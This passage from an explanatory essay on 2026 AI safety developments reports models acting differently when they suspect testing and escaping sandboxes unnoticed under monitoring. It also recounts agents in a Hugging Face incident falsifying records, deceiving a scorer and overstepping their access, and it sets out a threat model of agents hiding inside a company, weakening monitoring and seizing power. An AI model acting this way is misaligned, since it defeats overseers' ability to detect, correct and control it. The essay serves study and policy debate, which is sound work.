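The most direct evidence would come from changing only how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Researchers have altered Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader, and they could try to suppress the representation of being tested in a similar way. If Mythos 5.2 still broke out of the sandbox in about 3 per cent of scenarios after that change, Anthropic would have good reason to credit its training. A rise towards 39 per cent would suggest that the model had mainly learned to behave when it thought it was being tested. cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing about the size or direction of this effect. Under the company's guidelines, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

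Bad behaviour during a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded on weak evidence that a real person was simulated, so a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real may also misbehave outside tests.

Companies could also estimate how many failures they are missing. Suppose one monitor finds 60 failures and another finds 50, including 30 that the first also found. The second monitor found half of the failures that the first one found. If the two work independently, the second probably finds about half of all failures, so there are about 100. Together the monitors found 80, so they both missed about 20. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too low if the monitors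 tend to miss the same failures, as two copies of one model probably would.

Another way is to stage failures and see whether the monitors catch them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims about their monitoring, such as that the monitors cover every internal use of AI, or that they would notice agents running an unauthorised operation on the company's computers. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

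These checks are becoming more important because monitoring is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the AISI paper behind the 96 per cent figure, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the paper, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning learn less if the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

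AISI also asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts. No earlier model had reached 15 per cent. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

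In Anthropic's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 broke out without being asked less often than Mythos 5 did. In AISI's test, where models were asked to break out unnoticed, it was more capable than earlier models. Karnofsky's account predicts this combination, but the results are only weak evidence for it, because any model that gets better at hacking will probably also get better at evading monitors.

OpenAI expects monitoring a model's written reasoning to get harder. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. It describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour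 that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Could Hugging Face be the last clear warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. Platformer reports that she thinks the attack went more than halfway towards a complete AI takeover. She was comparing it with typical cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together on projects that continued after individual agents had stopped running, and they looked for ways to falsify their records.

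Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and try hard to keep it going. They might weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models, which could extend the operation. Meanwhile, staff would be giving AI more of the company's work, and the agents could come to control how the company developed future models. Governments and armed forces might depend on those models by then, which would give the agents a way to seize power.

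She calls this plausible. In late August 2026, she predicted that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden operation within the next six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

Cotra thinks there may be no clearer warning because these agents hardly tried to hide from people. They aimed to deceive an automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have tried to deceive human investigators if they had had a reason to. Future agents may be more careful, and companies may conceal what they find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that the agents had used their administrator access to OpenAI's computers to set up a lasting operation there after the period that the outside investigators examined, but he thought the public evidence could not rule it out.

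One reader of Cotra's post asked how agents would take over, listing ways such as a sudden robot coup, biological weapons and superhuman persuasion, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. The clarification answers the point about timing, but it doesn't explain why the incident was more than halfway to a takeover, because Cotra was mainly measuring how far the agents were willing to go. They had shown much more cooperation and ambition than earlier agents, but nothing close to the ability to defeat a government or run a power station. If gaining that ability is the hard part, agents could be halfway to a takeover in their behaviour and still be very far from achieving one.

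Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagree more fundamentally. They think the attack was preventable and was a useful early failure of the kind the hopeful argument expects. Cotra also thinks it was lucky that the agents were so careless, but she does not expect the next ones to be as careless. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether companies improve their controls faster than agents get better at evading them.

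Correction may come too late if AI speeds up work on its capabilities more than it speeds up safety research. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. At 1.9 times the usual speed, developers would make almost two years' normal progress on capabilities in the year it took to solve a safety problem. AI may speed up safety research too, but probably less where people insist on checking the results themselves.

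### Changes already made

The companies changed some of their practices. In August, OpenAI announced changes to its research computers, testing and monitoring. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

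This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of a warning sign, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a long delay. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody outside the company can easily tell whether OpenAI had removed the cause of the deception or only the signs of it.

On 9 October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these actions. UK AISI had already paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and had resumed most of them by the start of October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

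These measures protect the public from accidents during testing, but they may also make tests less realistic. AISI originally gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and a model without access may be quicker to suspect that it is being tested. The measures also don't prevent accidents once customers are using the same models with internet access.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suit has not yet changed what any company must do, but if California won, other developers would expect to pay for similar failures, which would give them a financial reason to be more careful. Chatbots now respond better to suicidal users, which is some reason to think legal pressure can work, at least against failures that people can see.

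### Proposals for a common limit

The larger proposals would require companies or countries to act together. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. They included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei followed it in September with an essay, *We must pace the frontier*. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that no company had a robust solution and that all of them should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

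On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the limits only after showing that they had adequate safeguards for the next stage. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

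They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one case and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

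Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable by other means. Such a limit might slow the growth of reasoning that monitors cannot read, but OpenAI's own research suggests that the extra reinforcement learning could give models more control over the reasoning that monitors do read.

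The two companies thus agree that they need a common limit but disagree about how to measure it. That is more cooperation than might be expected from direct competitors, but neither is bound by anything yet. An agreement between them would leave out other developers, including some in other countries, so a pause by two companies, like a pause by one, might only change which company is in the lead.

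Some investors object that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition and threaten the development of freely available models. They have a point, since those companies might well help write the rules. An independent body that set the limits and checked compliance would reduce this problem, but no company can give it the powers it would need.

Governments have made less progress. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law. Cotra's six months end in February 2027, so agents may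 be able to hide inside an AI company before the G20 agrees on anything.
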